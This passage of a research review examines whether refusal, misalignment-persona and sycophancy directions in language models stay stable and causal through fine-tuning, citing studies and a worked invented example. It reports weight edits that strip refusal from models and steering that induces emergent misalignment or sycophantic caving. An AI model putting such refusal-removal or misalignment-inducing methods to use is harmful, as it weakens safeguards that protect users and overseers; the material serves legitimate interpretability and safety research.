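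Nadaf also added the subspace to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random vector of equal norm produced no misalignment at any strength.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Project the subspace out of the activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without projection, 27.5% with a random subspace |
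| Add the subspace to the original model | Up to 45.4% | 0% with a random vector |
| Project the subspace out of the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without projection |

Activation projection and gradient projection block different things, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other. Gradient projection prevents two kinds of weight matrix from learning new outputs along the subspace, but their original weights can still produce outputs along it when training elsewhere in the model changes their inputs. Another difference is that the activation-projection runs trained seven kinds of matrix, while the gradient-projection runs trained only two.

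The random control was a single draw, so it cannot by itself give a p-value below 0.5, and it was not matched for the amount of variance removed. More random subspaces would probably add little, since each would remove a similarly tiny share of the activations. A subspace matched in variance, or one for an unrelated concept, would be a much better test of whether the persona content matters.

The projection also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The score for giving bad advice in the training subject fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The model may have avoided broad misalignment only because it never learned the bad advice. Nadaf points out that both scores come from the same judgement of alignment, so the drop isn't an independent measurement. This also means the experiment can't separate blocking the spread of misbehaviour from blocking the misbehaviour itself. All the results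 come from one model.

The most relevant result for the stability of a direction comes from Nadaf, who took a subspace from before fine-tuning and projected it out of the already misaligned model during generation. This removed 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%), while projecting out a random subspace removed none, so the original subspace still had a causal role after fine-tuning. This result fills one cell of a transfer table, but a transfer ratio also requires the effect of a subspace extracted from the misaligned model. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether the remaining 64% depends on directions that appeared during training or on something no single subspace contains.

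Intervening during training is a different test because the optimiser can adapt to the intervention. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction throughout fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to training compensating for the constant subtraction. The experiment used one random seed per condition, but the result is a good reason not to treat subtraction and projection as interchangeable.

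### Transfer between related models

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested how well steering vectors transfer between published models. They froze each model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer to improve mathematical reasoning. They then inserted one model's vectors into another and computed a transfer ratio, where 0 is the recipient's performance without vectors and 1 is its performance with its own vectors.

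Each group contains models from one family with the same width and depth. This makes the transfer possible but doesn't show that one model was trained from another. Each Instruct model is a further-trained version of its Base model, so that pair resembles an early and a late checkpoint. The Qwen2.5-Math models were made by further pre-training general Qwen2.5 models on mathematical text, so neither Math nor Instruct is a later version of the other.

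| Vectors from → inserted into | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct → Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math → Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct → Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math → Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

In all three families, the vectors transferred better from Base to Instruct than from Instruct to Base, possibly because instruction tuning keeps most of what the base model's vectors act on and adds features that the base model lacks. Transfer between the separate branches was weak, and in one case it made the model worse. Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and instruction tuning largely preserve the steering directions. Their table supports this for transfer from Base to Instruct, but hardly for the other transfers.

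Even a high ratio doesn't mean that the vectors affect the same reasoning process in both models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding this word to the end of the prompt instead raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's effect. Related models share a vocabulary, so a vector that favours a useful opening word could transfer well even if the models' reasoning had diverged. Adding the same word to each recipient model's prompts would be a good control.

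A vector can't always be transferred from a model to the models derived from it. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by cutting parts out of Llama-3.1-8B and training what was left (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*). The smaller models have narrower activations, so a vector from the parent has too many dimensions to fit.

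### Controls from other fine-tunes and rejected directions

Gautam and colleagues found similar activation shifts for three consistency-training methods, all of which penalise differences in a model's internal states. In Gemma-3-4B, the cosine similarity between these shifts averaged 0.75 at the output of an attention layer and 0.79 at the output of the block that follows it.

They then added each method's average shift to the unmodified model at one site and compared the resulting change at a later site with the shifts from the other methods. The three similar methods reproduced one another's changes. Random vectors of the same norm gave cosines near zero, and the shift from ordinary instruction tuning gave no higher cosines. This is good evidence that not every fine-tune produces the shared shift. Within the residual stream, however, all the fine-tunes gave high cosines because the stream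 carries an added vector forward, so the useful comparisons were at the outputs of attention and other blocks.

Ordinary instruction tuning differs from consistency training in both data and objective. The fourth method, which trains on outputs, used the same sycophancy data as the other three, but its shift was nearly perpendicular to theirs, so the data alone don't explain why those three shifts are similar. However, on Gemma-3-4B this method reduced one measure of sycophantic bias only from 0.436 to 0.418, while the others reduced it to 0.104 or less. Its shift may differ because the training had so little effect.

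Aamir and Bin Adil's negative control was a direction that had failed validation. They studied capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer after the user objects. For each question, they contrasted activations from exchanges where the model capitulated with those where it kept its answer. A direction passed validation if its AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.70 and exceeded a threshold derived from 20 shuffles of the labels within each question.

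| Model | AUROC | Wrong answers after an objection, without ablation | Change after ablation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632, failed | 24.0% | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778, passed | 17.8% | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710, passed | 21.2% | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |

The Qwen2.5-7B data are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that ablating the rejected direction did nothing and that the accepted direction's effect must therefore come from removing a specific mechanism. The interval for the rejected direction includes −4.8, the effect of ablating the accepted one. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 if their errors are independent. The Llama-3.1-8B result is more informative because its interval excludes −4.8.

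The rejected direction also comes from a different model, so results from it can't rule out that Qwen2.5-7B would react the same way to many other ablations. Ablating shuffled-label directions in Qwen2.5-7B itself would test that.

The study also gives reason to be cautious about small effects. Switching to lower numerical precision changed the judge's verdict on 10 to 12% of exchanges. In Llama-3.1-8B, the software that allows interventions produced repetitive text in 13% of cases, while ordinary generation software did so in under 1% with the same weights. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore generated both sides of each comparison with the same software. Someone filling in a transfer table should do the same for every cell, including the runs without an intervention.

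### When the network compensates

Ablating a direction can have a small effect even when the direction carries a strong signal, because other parts of the network compensate for its removal, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many of the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the signal before the ablation.

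They gave four models true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons by a factor $\lambda$, where 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 reverses it. They measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict and fitted

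$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda .$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the components. It was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they opposed the original signal and did so less as the signal shrank. A straight line also predicted the effects of doses left out of the fit. These proportions apply only to components that Ahmad and colleagues had selected for writing words related to truth or falsity.

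Suppose a direction adds 10 units to refusal, and components later in the network respond by subtracting 6. Ablating the direction removes both effects, so refusal falls by only 4 units, which understates the direction's direct contribution. If further training increases the subtraction to 9 units, ablation lowers refusal by only 1, although the direction still adds 10. The transfer ratio can partly correct for this because its denominator, the effect of ablating the later checkpoint's own direction, shrinks for the same reason. But an effect of 1 unit is much harder to measure than an effect of 4.

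Steering has the same problem because the later components also counteract added signal. To measure the direct contribution, the team can record the later components' activations in an ordinary run and hold them at those values during the ablation. The team needs this direct effect to test whether the direction still carries the signal, but should use the net effect if the goal is to control the model.

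The same ablation can also be a different dose at different checkpoints. Suppose that at step 100, harmful prompts have a projection of 2 onto the direction and harmless ones have −2. Setting both to zero puts them at the midpoint, so $\lambda=0$. If training then shifts every projection up by 3, the values become 5 and 1, and zero lies below both. Setting the projections to zero now gives $\lambda=-1.5$ for harmful prompts, which is more than a complete reversal, and moves harmless prompts further from the original harmful value of 5. The team would be comparing removal at one checkpoint with strong steering at another. Setting the projections to the midpoint of the two class means at each checkpoint keeps the dose at $\lambda=0$.

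Later layers may also rebuild what an ablation removes, and ablating at many layers at once might prevent this. Henry tested this approach on concepts whose separation peaked at more than one layer. Ablating at every site reduced separation more than ablating at the best single site for 13 of 16 concepts in Qwen2.5-7B, but for none in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-2 XL. Henry suggests that ablating an early layer may change the activations so much that directions measured in the intact model no longer fit the later layers. Re-estimating each direction after the earlier ablations would test this, but a team using a transfer table would then no longer be applying the old directions.

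Removing a subspace from the weights can also leave the model sensitive to it. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the columns of the matrices that write into the residual stream. Adding the subspace back to the activations still brought out misaligned tendencies, starting at the same strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to remove.

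## Where similarity and causal effect disagree

Cosine similarity and steering experiments often give consistent results. In Maruyama and Pace's study of Olmo 3 7B, for example, the harmfulness directions from SFT onwards were similar to one another, and steering with them increased refusals, while the earliest directions differed from these and did not reliably control refusal. But a direction can also stay similar across checkpoints and lose its effect, or have the same effect as a direction with low cosine similarity to it.

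| | Effect persists | Effect disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Similar geometry | Harmfulness directions from Olmo 3 checkpoints after SFT | A weight edit against refusal that stayed in place while refusal largely returned, in the study by Glass and colleagues |
| Different geometry | Two directions with a cosine of 0.04 that both make a model misaligned, in work by Turner and colleagues | Harmfulness directions from the earliest Olmo 3 checkpoints |

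### An edit that stayed while refusal returned

Glass and colleagues edited five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An edit along a refusal direction cut the average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 90% to 6%. A separate edit along a brevity direction shortened the average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. In a total of 20 runs, the researchers then trained all the weights of each edited model, either by SFT on a general instruction dataset or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a model of human preferences scores highly.

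For refusal, they measured how much of the behavioural change survived by

$$\mathcal P=\frac{R_{\text{base}}-R_{\text{tuned}}}{R_{\text{base}}-R_{\text{edited}}},$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit lowered refusal from 96% to 1% and SFT brought it back to 51%, so $\mathcal P = 0.45/0.95 = 0.47$. The average over the five models was 0.31, which means that SFT removed 69% of the edit's effect. After RLHF the average was 0.98. About 0.1% of the SFT examples were explicit refusals, and Glass and colleagues think that this pressure brought refusal back. They did not vary the share of refusals to test this. The SFT and RLHF runs also used different data and settings, so the contrast doesn't show that RLHF is gentler in general.

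To find out whether training had undone the edit, they computed a recovery ratio for the weights:

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{tuned}}\rVert-\lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{orig}}\rVert-\lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}.$$

The measure is 0 if the weights along $d$ keep their edited strength and 1 if they regain their original strength. It averaged 0.004 over all 20 runs and 0.010 in the SFT runs with the refusal edit.

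The ratio $\rho$ could be small because fine-tuning did not change the weights along $d$. To check this, Glass and colleagues compared the size of the update along $d$ with its size along 1,000 random directions, each relative to the original weights along the same direction. The update averaged 1.21% along $d$ and 0.55% along the random directions, and the ratio between the two averaged 2.9 across runs. So fine-tuning changed the weights more along $d$ than along the random directions, but mostly in ways that did not reverse the edit. The random directions provide a baseline for the size of the update but not for $\rho$, which requires an edited direction. In the six runs where the edit had removed the direction completely, the update along $d$ had an average cosine of 0.071 with the original weights along $d$. Glass and colleagues infer that about 93% of the update did not contribute to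 reversing the edit, but measured by squared length the share is 99.5%.

Across the 20 runs, behavioural recovery and weight recovery had a correlation of +0.23 ($p = 0.32$). This is weak evidence that they are unrelated, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to +0.61. The tiny recovery ratios are more persuasive evidence of this.

Glass and colleagues also trained the five models without any edit. Their average refusal rate was 90% before SFT and 94% after, so ordinary SFT did not create the refusal behavior. Compared with these runs, which are a better reference than the original models, the refusal edit kept about 38% of its effect. In SOLAR-10.7B, where $\mathcal P$ was −0.04, it kept about 30%, because SFT had also raised refusal in the unedited model. After RLHF, responses averaged 95.9 tokens in the unedited models and 59.4 in models with the brevity edit, a gap of 36.5 tokens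 compared with 47.1 before training.

A small $\rho$ doesn't prove Glass and colleagues' conclusion that refusal must have returned through other pathways, though they may be right. On an input $z$, a matrix $W$ adds $d^\top Wz$ to the activation's component along $d$, and this depends on both the length of $d^\top W$ and its alignment with $z$. The original weights serve many kinds of input, so they may be almost perpendicular to any particular one. Gradient updates are roughly sums of multiples of the training inputs, so they can align much better with similar inputs. Suppose the edit removed the direction completely, the original $d^\top W$ had length 1 and a cosine of 0.05 with $z$, and the update along $d$ has length 0.02 and a cosine of 0.8. The update then restores $0.016/0.05 = 32\%$ of the signal, although $\rho$ is only 0.02. Projecting the fine-tuned model's activations on harmful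 prompts onto $d$ would show whether this happened.

Glass and colleagues also did not test whether the old direction still controls refusal after fine-tuning, for example by steering along it again. They hypothesize that it does not. Their results show that an intact edit does not guarantee that its effect will persist, but they do not show whether the direction itself lost its causal role.

### How much effect a cosine guarantees

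Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, directly compared the effects of several vectors on caving, in which a model switches to a wrong answer because the prompt hints at it. They added each vector at one layer of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors were the average activation shift that SFT had produced on multiple-choice questions without hints, the shift produced by placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, and the shift that SFT had produced on other kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of 120 test questions with hints on which the model chose the hinted wrong answer. Where two values appear, they are for layers 12 and 14.

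| Vector added to the base model | Cosine with the SFT vector | Hinted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT shift, multiple-choice questions | 1 | 87%, 88% |
| Shift from eight dialogue turns | 0.64, 0.72 | 53%, 62% |
| SFT shift, other prompts | 0.70, 0.68 | 28% |
| Random direction | – | 18%, 17% |

The base model chose the hinted answer 18% of the time without any added vector. The dialogue vector and the SFT vector from other prompts are about equally similar to the main SFT vector, yet the dialogue vector had a much larger effect. Differences in vector length may explain part of the gap, since Gupta and colleagues added the vectors without rescaling them.

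We can calculate how similar two directions must be before we can rely on them to have similar effects. Let $g$ be the unit vector along which a small push changes the behaviour fastest. To first order, the effect of pushing along a unit vector is proportional to its cosine with $g$. If the old direction is at an angle $\alpha$ to $g$ and the new direction is at an angle $\beta$ to the old one, the new direction's angle to $g$ can be anything from $|\alpha-\beta|$ to $\alpha+\beta$.

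Suppose the old direction has a cosine of 0.3 with $g$, an angle of about 72.5 degrees. A new direction with a cosine of 0.95 to the old one has turned by 18.2 degrees. In the worst case, it is 90.7 degrees from $g$ and has lost the whole effect. If the turn is random in a high-dimensional space, almost all of it is perpendicular to $g$, and the effect falls by only about 5%. Training isn't random, so the true loss could lie anywhere between about 5% and 100%.

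When the cosine is as high as 0.998, the effect in this example can change by at most about 20%, provided the rest of the model stays the same. In Olmo 3, the evaluation-awareness directions of Heidari and colleagues were at least this similar after SFT, but the effect of steering changed considerably between later stages. The small change in direction is therefore unlikely to be the cause. More likely, later layers came to respond differently, or the model's behaviour without steering changed.

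*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports both kinds of disagreement for vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors computed from different sets of questions had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them had no behavioural effect. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from one set of questions aligned with none of the others but still worked on questions from another set. However, that vector came from layer 3, and comparing vectors from different layers can lower the cosine even when their effects are related.

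### Different directions with the same effect

In companion work to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues looked for an activation direction behind the misbehaviour of their fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They subtracted the mean activation on aligned answers from the mean on misaligned answers. Adding this difference to the original model's activations caused it to give misaligned answers up to 50% of the time.

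The direction, extracted from a model that had learned bad medical advice through nine rank-1 adapters, also had an effect in a model that had learned dangerous sports advice through 336 rank-32 adapters. Ablating it in the second model reduced misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%, so the two fine-tunes evidently relied on something in common despite their different data and adapters.

A single rank-1 adapter can also make the model misaligned. Turner and colleagues found that the adapter's output vector $b$ had a cosine of only 0.04 with the difference-of-means direction at the same layer. In 5,120 dimensions, this is nearly 3 standard deviations above the mean of zero expected for uniformly random directions, but the component of $b$ along the difference-of-means direction accounts for only 0.16% of its squared length.

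Although this component is tiny, misalignment fell by 30% when Turner and colleagues removed it from $b$ in an adapter at layer 24. Ablating the same direction from the whole residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%, and ablating it at all layers together reduced it by 98%. These larger interventions also remove whatever the rest of the model writes along the direction, so their effects can't be attributed to $b$ alone. But they fit the idea that later layers turn much of $b$ into movement along the direction. When Turner and colleagues steered with each vector separately, the cosine between the resulting downstream activation shifts reached 0.42, well above the value for random vectors.

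The two vectors with a cosine of 0.04 have related effects even though they are almost perpendicular. Nabi's cosine of 0.453 in Qwen3-0.6B therefore can't establish that the old direction had lost its effect. The cosine of 0.04 doesn't itself measure drift during training, because those two vectors come from different recipes.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar variation across repeats of the same training. Out-of-context reasoning means using information from fine-tuning to answer kinds of questions that were not in the training data. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned to predict the outputs of a function, such as $f(x)=3x+2$, that was identified only by a code name, and then had to describe the function. A LoRA adapter at one layer was enough for this, and it pushed the activations along nearly the same line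 on almost every token. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the adapter with a single trained vector, which worked about as well when they added it wherever the code name appeared.

Five runs with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. The trained vectors also differed from the obvious candidate, the average activation for the real function minus the activation for its code name. That difference vector also worked well in early layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training finds a representation of the concept that the base model already has. If so, the trained vectors probably lead to that shared representation only after further layers process them, since the vectors are so different.

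Mutually perpendicular directions can have the same first-order effect. If $k$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors each have a cosine of $c$ with $g$, then $kc^2$ cannot exceed 1, because the squares of a unit vector's components add up to 1. With $c=0.2$, there can be up to 25 such vectors. Five such vectors could each have a cosine of up to about 0.45 with $g$.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a more general argument. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activation. If $Jv_0=0$, then

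$$J(v+v_0)=Jv ,$$

so adding $v_0$ to a steering vector changes nothing to first order. If $v$ has length 1 and $v_0$ is perpendicular to it with length 3, the new vector has a cosine of only 0.32 with the old one. In practice $J$ differs between prompts, so a vector that does nothing on one prompt may matter on another. A long $v_0$ can also push the activation out of the range where the approximation holds.

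The experiments are less convincing than the argument. One compared difference-of-means vectors with leading principal components. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the steered text scored nearly the same for five traits. Equal scores show an equal effect only if both vectors clearly changed the text, since the scores would also match if neither did. Another experiment added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the original steering vector. If the original vector had length 5, the sum would have a cosine of 0.98 with it, so similar behaviour would be unsurprising.

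### Changes in the rest of the network

A direction's effect also depends on other components of the model, and training can change those components without changing the direction. For example, the model may have a redundant pathway. Suppose it refuses when two signals add up to more than 1, and each contributes 1.5. Ablating either signal leaves refusal unchanged. If training weakens one signal to 0.5, ablating the other stops refusal, even though the ablated direction and its signal haven't changed.

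Gupta and colleagues found signs of redundancy in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In three models, resetting eight heads to the activations they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hint had changed. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. But in four of five models, ablating the most important single head reduced caving by at most 1 percentage point more than ablating a random head. Gupta and colleagues ablated single heads by a different method, so redundancy may not explain the whole difference. Redundancy could also explain why projecting the persona subspace out of the weight gradient did not prevent misalignment in Nadaf's experiments.

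Training can also change the components that read a direction. Gupta and colleagues tested something close to this in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, comparing the checkpoint after DPO with the final one after reinforcement learning. The final checkpoints responded more strongly to hints. In six middle layers, the researchers gave each checkpoint the other's attention patterns for the same prompt, which determine how much each token takes from every other token. For hints that suggested an answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's sensitivity 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

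As a control, they swapped the patterns in 20 random sets of six layers for each pair of checkpoints, and every set moved less than 30% of the difference. These sets excluded the layer with the main head that passes the hint on to the answer. In Tulu, earlier random sets that included this layer had moved 63% to 74% of the difference, so the difference can also act outside the six middle layers. Still, much of the change was in how the later checkpoint used the prompt. A vector that represented the hint could have stayed the same while gaining influence.

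Fine-tuning can also change how the network transforms a vector, even when the vector itself stays the same. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to detect when someone adds a steering vector to its activations. In both the base and fine-tuned models, a linear map plus a constant predicted fairly well how an added vector would shift later activations, with cosines of 0.79 and 0.83 on held-out cases. But the two maps predicted shifts in different directions. Inserting the base model's predicted shift into the fine-tuned model did not trigger detection, while inserting the fine-tuned model's predicted shift did.

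Finally, training may restore a behaviour that an edit removed, and the restored behaviour may use the same direction as before. After Nadaf's edit to the weights, almost all of the re-extracted persona subspace lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. If refusal returned along a different direction in the models that Glass and colleagues studied, a newly extracted direction should differ from the old one, and ablating it should reduce refusal more than ablating the old one.

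### Steering during training and afterwards

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found that whether fine-tuning made use of a misaligned persona the model could already represent depended on the fine-tuning method. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. The average activation shift had a cosine of +0.11 with the persona direction for LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. They did not find the same strong effect of low-rank LoRA in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

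A cosine much larger in magnitude was less informative about behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt also measured movement along the axis from the base model to the instruction-tuned one. Every fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model moved back towards the base, with cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80, whether it was trained on insecure or secure code, with LoRA or full fine-tuning. But only LoRA on insecure code produced clear misalignment.

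In a causal test, adding one model's persona direction to another model that shared only its pretraining made an average of 2.8% of answers misaligned across three training seeds, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. A fourth seed produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction. In a separate model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own persona direction reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left it near 22%.

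Cosine similarity alone would have suggested the wrong order for the effects of two interventions. The insecure-code and medical directions had a whitened cosine of 0.27, but ablating the persona direction from insecure-code training did not reduce misalignment in the medical model. The medical and sports directions had a whitened cosine of only 0.10, yet Turner and colleagues used a medical direction to reduce misalignment in a sports model. The two studies used different model sizes and training methods, which may explain the difference.

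Steering can have the opposite effect when applied during training. Nadaf reports that steering away from the persona increased misalignment during full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. The increase held up over three training seeds, with misalignment rising on average from 24.2% to 49.7%, while matched random directions gave 15.5% to 19.4%.

The optimiser could cause this by compensating for the steering. For example, if the training data favour a shift of 4 along the persona direction and steering subtracts 3, the weights have to learn a shift of 7. When the steering stops, the full 7 remains. Under this explanation, the intervention backfires because the direction keeps its causal role.

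Drake and Eberstadt attribute this reversal to the training data, not to the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. With insecure code, keeping fine-tuning perpendicular to the persona direction reduced misalignment. But this intervention differs from subtracting a constant vector, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the data. In a single-seed test on the 7-billion-parameter model, steering towards the persona during training on insecure code produced no more misalignment than the random controls did. A direction that changes behaviour in a finished model may therefore fail to instil the same behaviour when applied during training.

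### The case for measuring similarity, and its limits

Similarity measures need little enough compute to use at every checkpoint. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that, for most of 36 datasets, a vector from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. Computing a vector from 150 pairs takes about 300 forward passes and no generated text. Comparing weight directions doesn't require running the model at all. By contrast, a column of a transfer table with 119 controls and 100 prompts requires about 12,000 generated answers, each scored by a judge.

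A cosine of 0.95 with a nearly exact vector corresponds to a reliability of about 0.90, so two directions estimated from separate sets of 150 pairs would have a noise ceiling of about 0.90. A team that wants to detect smaller changes needs more examples.

Internal measures can also detect differences that behavioural tests are too coarse to show. Nadaf collected 400 judged answers from each fine-tuned model. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and models trained on the same code presented as teaching material gave 4.5% to 8.0%, so the behavioural test did not show the expected difference. But the first gradient step on insecure code pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first step on the teaching version did. Internal measures are also useful when a behaviour is too rare or too dangerous to elicit often.

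Weight measurements can rule out explanations that a behavioural test would leave open. Those by Glass and colleagues are good evidence that fine-tuning did not simply reverse the edit, which the return of refusal alone could not have shown. Someone who only maintains a frozen probe can check its scores without any steering.

To show that a direction still causes a behaviour at a later checkpoint, a team has to intervene on it at that checkpoint. A high cosine between the old and new directions doesn't show whether the layers that use them have changed, and two directions with a low cosine may still have the same effect downstream. Cosines can help a team decide which checkpoints to test first, but it should also test some where the cosine stayed high. Otherwise it would miss any case in which the direction barely changed but lost its effect.

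## A complete test, worked through with numbers

In this invented example, a team fine-tunes a chat model to refuse requests for dangerous information. The model has 32 layers and activations of width 4,096. The team runs the fine-tuning five times, each for 400 steps with a different random seed, and tests whether the refusal direction at step 100 is still the same at step 400.

### Decisions before the first measurement

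Before looking at any of the five runs, the team writes down what it will measure and what would count as success.

| Decision | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim about geometry | The directions from steps 100 and 400 are more similar than arbitrary contrasts between the same prompts |
| Claim about cause | At step 400, ablating the step-100 direction lowers refusal at least half as much as ablating the step-400 direction, and more than matched controls do |
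| Layer | 18, for both extraction and ablation |
| Measures | Signed cosine between differences of means over 400 prompts; refusal rate on 400 other requests, with incoherent answers counted as refusals |
| Thresholds | A cosine above the 95th percentile for shuffled-label directions; an ablation effect with p ≤ 0.05 |

Requiring half of the effect is a judgement call, but the team can't change the threshold after seeing the results. The team counts incoherent answers as refusals because an ablation that makes the model produce nonsense would otherwise look successful. Similarly, in Paul's study, adapters built from steering vectors passed the criterion for harmful compliance only because a safety classifier labelled their repetitive nonsense as unsafe, and Paul calls that pass invalid.

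The team chose layer 18 using a sixth, pilot run, which it then excluded from the analysis. If it had computed the cosine at all 32 layers and reported the highest, the 95th percentile would have been too low a threshold. If the layers were independent, an arbitrary contrast would exceed it in at least one layer with probability $1-0.95^{32}\approx 81\%$. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

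Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this kind of inflation in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer by its score on the test data instead of on separate validation data raised the best score by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst case. The inflation can be larger when there are more places to search. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched 1,089 locations in the language model Mistral-7B for ones where the arrangement of demographic groups matched their real survey answers. For groups defined by race and religion, the best location had a correlation of 0.45, but between 0.21 and 0.32 on data not used to choose it.

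A team that can't do a pilot run can choose the layer by cross-validation on the training prompts, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does for its probes. This is less suitable for an intervention, because the best layer for probing may not be the best for steering. In one speech-recognition experiment in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), probes worked best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23, although in another the best layers were nearly the same. The invented team therefore chose the layer where ablation had the largest effect in the pilot run.

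Publishing such a plan in advance is called pre-registration. Aamir and Bin Adil committed their hypotheses, thresholds and order of experiments to a public repository before collecting data. They used a fixed rule to assign each question either to extracting the direction or to testing it. One of their predictions failed, and they postponed an ablation on Qwen2.5-14B because they lacked the budget, although the plan required it. Readers know about both because the plan is public.

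### The similarity result

The cosine between the directions at steps 100 and 400 averages 0.62 over the five runs. For the shuffled-label comparison, the team applies each shuffle to the same prompts at both steps and in every run, then averages the resulting cosines over the five runs.

| Reference | Value | How 0.62 compares |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions in 4,096 dimensions | Mean 0, standard deviation 0.016 | About 40 standard deviations higher |
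| Shuffled-label directions | Median 0.55, 95th percentile 0.66 | Above the median, below the threshold |
| Direction for formal versus casual writing | 0.58 | Slightly higher |
| Noise ceiling | 0.85 | Clearly lower |

The two directions are much more similar than random directions would be, but the geometric claim fails. If the shuffled values roughly follow a normal curve, about 15% of arbitrary contrasts between these prompts persist at least as well as the refusal direction does. The formality direction persists almost as well. The similarity could come entirely from the model representing these prompts similarly at both steps.

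The test has little power if the shuffled directions contain much of the real one, so refusal could fail it and still be especially stable.

The reliability is 0.85 at both steps, so the corrected cosine is $0.62/0.85\approx 0.73$ if the estimation errors are independent. It would be a mistake to compare this value with 0.66 and declare success, because the team hasn't corrected the shuffled values. The errors also aren't independent here, because the team used the same prompts at both steps. Taking the shuffled median of 0.55 as the cosine between the errors, the true cosine $c$ satisfies

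$$0.62 = 0.85\,c + 0.15\times 0.55 ,$$

which gives $c\approx 0.63$. The direction has turned by about 51 degrees, and estimation error explains little of it.

### The intervention and the verdict

At step 400, the models refuse 70% of the test requests on average. The team ablates each run's step-400 direction and then, separately, its step-100 direction.

| Run | Cosine | Drop in refusal, step-400 direction | Drop in refusal, step-100 direction | Transfer ratio |
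|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 27 points | 15 points | 0.56 |
| B | 0.57 | 21 | 19 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.67 | 30 | 26 | 0.87 |
| D | 0.60 | 18 | 11 | 0.61 |
| E | 0.62 | 24 | 19 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 24 | 18 | 18/24 = 0.75 |

The controls are 99 shuffled-label directions that carry about as much activation variance as the step-100 direction. The team averages each control's effect over the five runs. The mean across controls is about zero, so the team doesn't need to subtract it before computing the transfer ratio. The largest control effect is a drop of 7 points, which is smaller than the observed effect, so $p = (0+1)/(99+1) = 0.01$.

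Relying on a single random control could have been misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) first compared its ablations in the Pythia 1B model with one random set of attention heads, which gave a value of 36%. Eight more random sets averaged 8%, and the first set's value was the highest of the nine.

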